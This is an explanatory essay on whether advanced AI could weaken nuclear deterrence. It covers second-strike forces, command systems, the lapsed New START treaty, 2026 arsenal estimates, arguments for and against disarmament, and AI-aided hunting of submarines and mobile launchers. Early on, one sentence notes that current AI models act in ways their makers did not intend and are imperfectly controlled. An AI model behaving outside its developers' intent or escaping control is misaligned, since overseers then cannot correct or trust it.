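# Advanced AI and the case for renewed nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament efforts

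## What keeps nuclear weapons in check today?

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Part of the explanation is fear of retaliation, and another part is treaties that limit who may own the weapons and, until recently, limited how many the two largest owners could deploy. Researchers and officials now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could upset the balance that rests on fear, and whether states should respond with new work on the treaties, which are in poor shape.

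"Advanced AI" means the most capable AI systems of late 2026 and the stronger ones their developers expect to build next, including military systems that use the same methods. Current models finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, find large numbers of security flaws in software, and have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They also behave in ways their makers did not intend, and methods for controlling them are imperfect. How much nuclear forces use such systems is mostly secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. The working assumption is that it mainly does support jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators.

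### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by making the likely harm to it exceed the gain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the standard account of how this works with nuclear weapons in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A state can deter a rival with fewer warheads than the rival has, as long as it has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. While both sides have that ability, attacking first is suicidal.

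This limits what even a much stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy pointed out that the US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage on matters that Russia's leaders care about enough to run a nuclear risk. Much conflict still takes place within that limit. In May 2025 India struck targets deep inside Pakistan during a fight that lasted days. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists it as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

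The threat to this arrangement is a counterforce strike, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces meant to prevent or limit retaliation. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 single-warhead missiles, and the leaders of each would consider the loss of ten cities ruinous. If A's best surprise attack would leave B with 60 missiles, A has nothing to gain by attacking, and B can wait out even a frightening crisis. The same holds with the roles reversed, so neither side gains by striking first, a condition called crisis stability.

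Suppose A gets much better at finding and hitting missiles, so that an attack with all 100 of its own would leave B with only five. In a crisis, B's leaders would then have a reason to fire before they lose their force. A's leaders can foresee this, so they would have a reason to fire sooner still, even if neither side wants a war.

In calmer times, B will want more missiles. If one in twenty missiles survives, B needs 200 to expect ten survivors, and A must then build another 100 to keep one aimed at each of B's. The two sides therefore also lose arms-race stability, the condition in which neither feels pressed to build more weapons. This can happen even if A's improvement isn't real, as long as B believes it is. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for disarmament. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*,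 Kimball (2026) warned that AI tracking of nuclear forces could provoke both early strikes and larger arsenals by eroding confidence in retaliation.

### Silos, launchers on the move, and submarines

B has another option, which is to make its missiles harder to destroy. States have done this in three main ways.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Silos are easy to find, and outside researchers have mapped China's newest ones from commercial satellite images. Their concrete protects them from all but a very close hit. The new Chinese silos also stand about three kilometres apart, so one warhead is unlikely to destroy two of them. An attacker therefore needs at least one accurate warhead per silo, and the owner may be able to fire its missiles before those warheads land.

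Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles. They survive by moving along roads and hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, so an attacker can't rely on their last known location. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, judge that because of China's tunnels and mountains, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. Bombers can also survive by moving. They are vulnerable on the runway, but crews can scatter them or get them into the air on warning, and a commander can recall them afterwards.

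Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely and distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single one has probably failed. However, ordinary radio also barely penetrates seawater, which makes it harder to get orders to the crew.

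Countries choose among these methods according to geography and politics. The United States has silos, bombers and submarines but no road-mobile missiles, because the public would not tolerate them on the highways. Russia and China do have road-mobile missiles. Britain relies on submarines alone.

### From sensor to order

Missiles that survive an attack can deter an adversary only if launch orders can reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to warn of attack and to order or withhold a launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) describes the purpose of US NC3 as letting the president make decisions that are "both informed and executable". By some estimates, it consists of 250 systems on the ground, in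 the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that these systems must keep working during and after an attack.

In the United States, the chain runs roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile and help show where it is going. Staff at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado combine the two kinds of data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes, and judge whether the attack is real. Senior officers brief the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use and chooses among options that military planners drew up in advance. The president authenticates the choice with a code, the military turns it into a coded order, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft check the order before acting on it. The same system must also prevent any launch the president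 has not ordered and stop a nuclear exchange once one has begun.

China's launch process starts from a lower level of readiness, since China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues describe six stages: everyday readiness, three rising grades of preparation, a preparatory order that gives units their timing, and a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, the body that controls the armed forces.

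How long leaders have to decide on a nuclear response depends on whether they plan to wait for an attack to land. Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. It saves silo missiles that a counterforce strike would otherwise destroy, but it makes the decision depend on accurate sensors. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and less from a submarine close to the coast, so a president might have only minutes to decide. SIPRI counts 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Both governments insist that the ability to launch before impact is necessary and stabilising.

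China may also be moving toward a launch-on-warning posture. The Pentagon points to its new silos, its early-warning satellites (probably five by early 2025) and its launch-on-warning exercises. In a drill in November 2021, umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander launched immediately instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues don't regard this as proof of a changed posture. The battalion may have been conventional, and the ability to launch quickly is also useful to a state that doesn't plan to launch on warning.

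### What the treaties do

Non-proliferation means preventing more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons, with or without reductions. Disarmament means reducing nuclear arsenals, with the final aim of eliminating them. A state can favour one of these and resist another. The United States and Russia, for example, have long worked to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons while planning to keep their own. They have also signed arms control treaties that capped deployed warheads without requiring either country to dismantle those in storage.

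The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the central agreement limiting nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967. The rest promise never to acquire one and accept inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that every party will pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets, and the parties have argued for decades about whether the five are honouring it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

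Frustration with Article VI led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. The NPT tolerates five arsenals while their owners negotiate, but the ban treaty forbids its members to possess, test, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join by destroying its arsenal on an agreed timetable. None has joined, so the ban binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will make ownership less respectable, but the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) found that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

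### Arsenals and agreements in late 2026

The best public estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers work from satellite images, official statements and leaks. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that they keep up to date, give these figures for the start of 2026:

| State | Warheads available to the military | Total, with retired warheads |
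|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads was about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the decline since then came in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026.

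No treaty now limits any of these arsenals by number. The last such treaty was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) describes the inspections, data exchanges and notifications that came with it. These measures ended before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

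In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. American officials objected that it covered neither Russia's shorter-range weapons nor China. Russia says it will respect the old limits for as long as the United States does, but this restraint is voluntary and neither side can send inspectors to check it. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that negotiations on a successor had still not begun.

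The NPT remains in force, but its last three review conferences have ended without a consensus document. The conferences take place about every five years, and the latest ended on 22 May 2026. The immediate cause of its failure was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Meanwhile, the five nuclear-weapon states were working together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

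AI also came up at the review conference. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), an early draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to the danger of mixing conventional and nuclear forces, but negotiators dropped both points before the talks ended without consensus. The next conference is due in 2031.

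China's build-up is the largest change in the arsenals themselves. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, and since 2020 it has dug some 320 silos for quick-firing solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues observe that this forecast seems to assume growth will continue at the 2019 to 2023 rate, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads in 2025. It is also unclear how many of the silos are in use. The Pentagon says more than 100 hold missiles, but a search of commercial satellite images found no widespread loading. Even 1,500 warheads, the highest figure the Pentagon has projected (for 2035), would be less than half the current American stockpile.

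Some American officials think China wants parity, or the means to coerce its neighbours. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that China's main motive is fear that its old, small force could not survive an American counterforce strike and then get past American missile defences. On this reading, China is country B. The silos and warning satellites fit that account well, although much of the same hardware would also be useful for coercion. Beijing says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it has never defined that minimum. Zhang expects the force's eventual size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds.

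## What was the case for disarmament before AI?

People have argued since 1945 for giving up nuclear weapons. Some of their arguments support smaller arsenals, some support handling existing weapons more carefully, and only a few support having none. Advocates often don't distinguish between these goals, so it helps to ask which one each argument supports.

### Blast, fire and famine

The humanitarian argument for disarmament is that a nuclear war would kill civilians in numbers that no war aim could justify, many of them in countries that took no part, and that governments can't rule out such a war while they keep nuclear weapons. When the ban treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres said the total elimination of nuclear weapons is "the only guarantee they will never be used again" (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*,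 2026).

The largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war are for famine rather than blast. Soot from burning cities can stay in the stratosphere for years if it rises that high, because no rain falls there to wash it out, and it would block sunlight that crops need. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in 1983. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, reports the best-known recent estimates of more than two billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

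Those totals depend heavily on the scenario. In the worst case modelled, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities, kill 360 million people directly and send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Within four years, the world's crops yield about 90% fewer calories. In the smallest case, 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities kill 27 million people directly, cut crop calories by 7% and leave about 255 million people without food. To reach the two-billion figure, the two countries would have to use at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons. That would be difficult, because they have about 360 warheads between them, many of them probably much smaller.

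The modellers also assumed that countries would stop trading food. If people ate all the grain they now feed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest modelled India-Pakistan war. Many of the projected deaths therefore depend on what governments do after the war.

Scientists also dispute how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a detonation and found that most of the smoke would stay in the lower atmosphere. Critics object to the choice of target. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) reports that Reisner's team modelled the area around a country club in Atlanta, with an estimated 0.14 grams of fuel per square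 centimetre in the target area and 0.91 across the whole simulation. Experience from the Second World War suggests that firestorms can develop above about 4 grams per square centimetre.

Redfern and colleagues ran their own fire simulations, in which smoke rose higher in damp air and stayed lower in wind or stable air. Reisner's team had assumed dry, stable air and a moderate wind, all of which reduce the amount of soot that reaches high altitude. However, Redfern's study isn't neutral, because one of its co-authors, Owen Toon, helped develop the nuclear winter theory. Its simulated fires also burned logging debris rather than buildings.

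*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models, left out radioactive fallout as instructed, and did not estimate the outcomes of particular wars. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how modern cities would burn or how societies would react. It also thought many older studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed in the five-billion estimate. That estimate is best read as a worst case, but a much smaller famine could still kill hundreds of millions.

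Defenders of deterrence accept that nuclear war would be horrific, but argue that fear of it keeps leaders from starting one. Nuclear winter might even strengthen that fear. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes "self-assured destruction", in which a country that launched its whole arsenal would ruin itself through the resulting cold, even if no one retaliated. But if that is right, the largest arsenals are bigger than their owners could sensibly use. The humanitarian argument therefore strongly supports deep cuts. Whether it supports eliminating nuclear weapons depends on how likely a war is.

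### False alarms

The accident argument for disarmament is that warning systems and the organisations that run them make mistakes, and that leaders who plan to launch on warning have only minutes to catch one. On this view, a mistake will eventually go uncaught and lead to a nuclear launch.

There have been some near misses. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter crews took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

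On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Petrov later said he had doubted the warning because he didn't trust the new system, ground radars had detected nothing, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Investigators concluded that the system had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

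In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about it in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews.

IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, credits human judgement and luck for the world's survival. The same history also fits a calmer explanation, that people had a second source of information each time and used it. A few caught errors aren't enough to estimate how often people would miss one.

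In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a system with many interacting parts and little slack between them will eventually fail in ways its designers never imagined. Adding backups may not help, because each backup is another part that can interact with the rest. In the 1960s, for example, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, commanders could have lost contact with the base and the bomber at the same time, just as they would have expected in a Soviet strike.

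*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate between Sagan and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, extended the disagreement to newer nuclear states. Sagan thought that these states lack adequate controls over their weapons, while Waltz thought that they would use the weapons to deter threats and keep the peace. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls this an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. But that argument counts every accident as a catastrophe, and most accidents with nuclear weapons have ended like the one at Thule. The false alarms most strongly support the case against launching on warning, because a country that can retaliate from submarines hours later has less need to rely on satellites that have given false warnings before.

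### Small yearly risks

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* argues that even if the chance of nuclear war in any one year is low, the total chance grows for as long as the weapons exist. If the yearly chance is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% a year, that is about 22% over 50 years and 39% over a century. At 1% a year, it is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Advocates conclude that if the world keeps nuclear weapons, someone will eventually use them.

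The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the yearly chance of nuclear war does not fall much over time. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of a war ever happening would be only about 18%. The argument therefore supports reducing the yearly risk by whatever means work. It supports abolition only if that risk would be lower still in a disarmed world, where states could rebuild the weapons.

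*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of expert opinion. In it, 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table shows their answers alongside results from earlier surveys collected in the paper. The yearly rates for 2024 are rough conversions using the formula above.

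| Year and respondents | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | Same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
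| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

A sample of the American public gave 10%, or about 0.5% a year. The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different events, and a single bomb is much more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But the 2024 experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of five. Over 50 years, the experts' rate would mean a risk of about 12%, and the superforecasters' rate about 2.5%.

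Respondents worried more about wars than malfunctions. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of catastrophe, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. An accidental detonation would not change the median forecast. Respondents also thought that six modest policies, none of which required abolishing nuclear weapons, would together cut the risk by about half.

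There is little historical record to check these numbers against. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. The chance of that would have been 92% if the yearly risk had been 0.1% throughout, and 44% if it had been 1%. Only yearly risks above about 3.6% fit the record very badly. Forecasters also can't practise on nuclear wars, and those who are skilled at other questions still seem to disagree on this one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

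### Promises and threats

Some arguments for disarmament don't depend on the odds of nuclear war. The legal argument is that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are breaking their word, because they are not holding the disarmament negotiations that Article VI of the NPT requires. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously found a duty to conclude such negotiations as well as to pursue them. The judges also found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but they could not agree on whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake, which is the case nuclear-armed states plan for.

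The ban treaty closes the gap only for its members. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but did not settle its long-term funding. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies".

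The moral argument starts from the principle that deliberately killing civilians is wrong. Deterrence works only if a state is ready to kill them, or at least convinces its enemies that it is. On this argument, the policy is wrong even if no one ever fires. Defenders answer that a threat which prevents a war can save more lives than it endangers. Kimball thinks the need for credibility undermines this defence, because it leads states to build more usable weapons, rehearse limited nuclear wars and sometimes threaten their rivals openly. Kimball calls deterrence a scheme for "making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable". Whether that trade is a good one depends on how much deterrence changes each probability.

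### More owners and higher bills

The proliferation argument is that the nuclear states must disarm to stop the weapons from spreading, because other countries will not renounce them forever while a few keep them. Each new nuclear state adds new rivalries and new chances of error. The Nation's *Reaching Zero* recounts that an international commission set up by Japan and Australia feared that a few more owners would push the world past a "tipping point" into a "cascade" of proliferation. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half.

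The predicted cascade of new nuclear states has not happened so far. Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel, and there are nine today. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped create the theory of deterrence, doubted that disarmament by the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT would do much to restrain North Korea or Iran. Both governments have security reasons for wanting a bomb that don't depend on the size of France's arsenal. But nuclear weapons spread this slowly under the NPT, with inspections and a good deal of American pressure, so the slow spread isn't evidence that the bargain behind the treaty is unnecessary.

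The simplest argument for disarmament, and probably the weakest, is that governments could spend the money on something else. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. But a state that gave up its nuclear weapons might feel that it needed larger conventional forces, and Waltz (1990) argued in *Nuclear myths and political realities* that nuclear weapons offer security "at reasonable cost". The expense is a good reason not to build more weapons than deterrence requires, but it doesn't help determine how many that is.

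### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

The main argument against abolition is that nuclear weapons are the most likely reason there has been no third world war. The Second World War began only 21 years after the First ended, but the great powers have not fought a general war in the eight decades since the Second ended.

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the essay that led to the later debate with Sagan, that nuclear weapons could make war less likely in three ways. First, a country fighting a nuclear state risks more retaliation the more it wins, so it has little reason to start a war. Second, leaders take more care when mistakes could be fatal. Waltz contrasted Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory, with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Third, a country that can punish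 any invader no longer has an old motive for war, which was to seize a neighbour's land as a buffer.

We can't rerun history without nuclear weapons to test whether they kept the peace. Waltz credited the long peace to both nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers, and that division has ended. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) cites an account by Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, that explains why Washington and Moscow never fought and doesn't mention nuclear deterrence. Still, deterrence has a plausible mechanism and eighty years of results consistent with it, which is more than most theories of war can offer, so it would be rash to assume that the weapons made no difference.

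### The race to rearm

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked why anyone should expect a disarmed world to be safer. Governments can destroy warheads, but their scientists will still know how to build them. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet within six years a country at war had invented, built and used them. A former nuclear power would need far less time, perhaps weeks. It could also cheat by hiding plutonium. Schelling noted that enough for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment.

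If two disarmed powers approached a major war, each would have to assume that the other would start to rebuild its arsenal, so each would rush to rebuild first. Whichever succeeded could bomb its rival's laboratories and factories, or demand surrender while its own stockpile grew. Knowing this, both would keep plans ready in peacetime to rearm and to destroy the other's facilities. Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". This is the same instability that arises between countries A and B when their missiles are vulnerable, except that the targets are laboratories and factories.

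Bollfrass replied that Schelling exaggerated the value of a few bombs, since destroying cities has rarely won wars and a handful of weapons would not defeat an army. Bollfrass also argued that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a bomb, and that the great powers would never have reached zero unless they had already improved their relations and agreed on a swift conventional response to cheating. That last point is reasonable for the day the final warhead is dismantled, but relations may sour again in the decades that follow, and Schelling was worried about a later war. The exchange suggests that abolition might be safe after a political transformation but could be quite dangerous without one.

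### An unfinished argument

Schelling was responding to the last serious revival of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. In 2007 four veterans of American security policy, Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and President Obama adopted the goal in Prague in 2009. The two sides agreed more than the tone of their debate suggests. Schelling accepted that drastic reductions made sense and expected Washington and Moscow to make them, so the disagreement was mostly about whether to eliminate the last few hundred weapons.

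A rough calculation shows why the dispute was so hard to settle. The Second World War killed about 80 million people. If a nuclear war would kill five billion, deterrence has to prevent about sixty wars on that scale for each nuclear war it fails to prevent, to break even in lives. At the experts' rate of 0.25% a year, or one nuclear war in 400 years, it would have to prevent a world war every six or seven years, which is hard to believe. If a nuclear war would kill only the 360 million who die directly in the same scenario, preventing one world war every 90 years would be enough, a rate that is easy to accept. The calculation favours abolition because it assumes that a disarmed world would have no nuclear wars and because it overstates the death toll, since the experts' forecast includes much smaller wars. Even so, it shows that whether deterrence appears to save lives on balance can depend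 on a dispute about how smoke rises over burning cities.

In 2009, Schelling saw "no sign" of a nuclear arms race among the existing powers and warned against trading that quiet for the risks of disarmament. That quiet has since ended. China is quickly expanding its arsenal, and no treaty limits the number of weapons in any arsenal. This weakens the case for leaving things as they are, but it doesn't make a race to rearm any less likely in a world without nuclear weapons.

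Waltz relied on a different assumption, that nuclear forces would remain able to survive a surprise attack. He reasoned that battleships become obsolete when a rival builds a better one, but missiles don't have to fight other missiles, so new technology would matter little unless someone built a defence that could stop them.

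## Could AI help one state destroy another's nuclear forces?

Analysts disagree about whether Waltz's assumption will hold once states have advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike capability to survive, but with an arms race. By contrast, Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a country with a large lead in AI could become able to disarm its rivals by the mid-2030s.

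They largely agree that an attacker would have to find submarines at sea, find mobile launchers on land, destroy silos before their missiles launch, keep the other side from ordering retaliation in time, and shoot down whatever survives. It would have to do nearly all of this at once, and it could never rehearse against the real targets. Success at one task can make up for some failure at another, since good missile defences could shoot down missiles from a few launchers the attacker missed. Pimpale adds that politics is also an obstacle, since leaders have been unwilling to kill tens of millions of people with fallout.

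### How many missiles would survive?

Suppose country A attacks 100 mobile launchers belonging to country B, and destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If A improves to 0.99 per launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is still only about 37%. The table also shows the results if A's missile defences stop 95% of B's remaining missiles, assuming each missile carries one warhead.

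| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Chance that no missile gets through A's defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 61% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 78% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.5% |

Without missile defences, the attacking state needs a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher to have a 90% chance of escaping retaliation. Missile defences make a much lower success rate sufficient. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay on the subject, Pimpale therefore treats missile defence as the part that makes the whole plan workable.

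These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. In practice, failures often share a cause. If B discovers a kind of camouflage that defeats A's image-recognition software, B will put it on every launcher. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A's tracking works as intended and A destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and a 10% chance that B's camouflage works and that probability falls to 0.59. The average probability of destroying a launcher is still 0.95. But the chance that no launcher survives rises from 0.6% to 33%, and there is a 10% chance of a outcome in which about 41 launchers survive.

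Correlated failures therefore make both complete success and disaster more likely than if failures were independent. A's leaders can learn little from a good average in trials, because the main danger is that their whole method is wrong in a way only B knows about. Different parts of the attack can also fail together. If news of the plan leaked, B could send its launchers onto the roads and its submarines to sea, and prepare to fire its silo missiles at the first warning.

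### Submarines

The United States has come close before to solving the hardest of these problems, finding submarines at sea. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American targets. The US Navy placed listening devices there, in a layer of the ocean where sound travels for hundreds of miles, and sent ships and aircraft to search the rough locations they provided. Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in defended waters near home, known as bastions, so the Americans towed listening equipment behind ships and tapped undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

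That advantage has probably gone. Submarines became quieter, and in 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that in a crisis the United States could be sure of finding even China's missile submarines, which most experts consider noisier than Russia's. The episode shows that a state's nuclear forces can become vulnerable for a time without a rival taking advantage of it. Winter-Levy notes that the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

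AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues. Sonar picks up faint sounds, magnetic detectors respond to a steel hull, and radar satellites may detect the slight wake that a submerged boat leaves on the surface. If a navy divided the ocean into ten million patches and searched them with a sensor that gives a false alarm in 1% of patches, it would get 100,000 false alarms. If it counted only patches where two independent sensors agreed, it would get 1,000, and with three sensors it would get ten. But if each sensor detects a real submarine only half the time, all three will detect it only one time in eight. Better software can improve on this rule by weighing partial evidence, although it can't recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

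Each sensor has physical limits. Pimpale's survey finds that wakes show up best when a submarine is shallow or fast. Satellite lasers can reach submarines down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud, and neither lasers nor radar can see beneath sea ice. A magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a detector eight times as sensitive. Pimpale concedes that no single method would be enough, and relies on a combination of satellites, better signal processing and uncrewed underwater vehicles that would follow each submarine once another system had found it.

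Winter-Levy doubts that such vehicles could cover much of the ocean. Most can't stay out for long or send messages without revealing themselves, and many would have to work in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A state can also make the search harder by jamming sensors, feeding them false data, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can use its own sensors to guard the bastions where its submarines patrol. *As the Undersea Grows More Contested*, an opinion article in Defense Daily, mentions reports that China is building an AI-assisted network on the seabed and on uncrewed vehicles to track American submarines in the western Pacific. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, think new defences are already making it harder for American attack submarines to reach their targets. These submarines would do much of the hunting in an attack on China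 or Russia.

Specialists who have studied the problem mostly agree with Winter-Levy. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real but gradual improvement. Sanchez saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) examined Chinese, Russian and American submarines and noted that the technologies used to hunt them can also protect them. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

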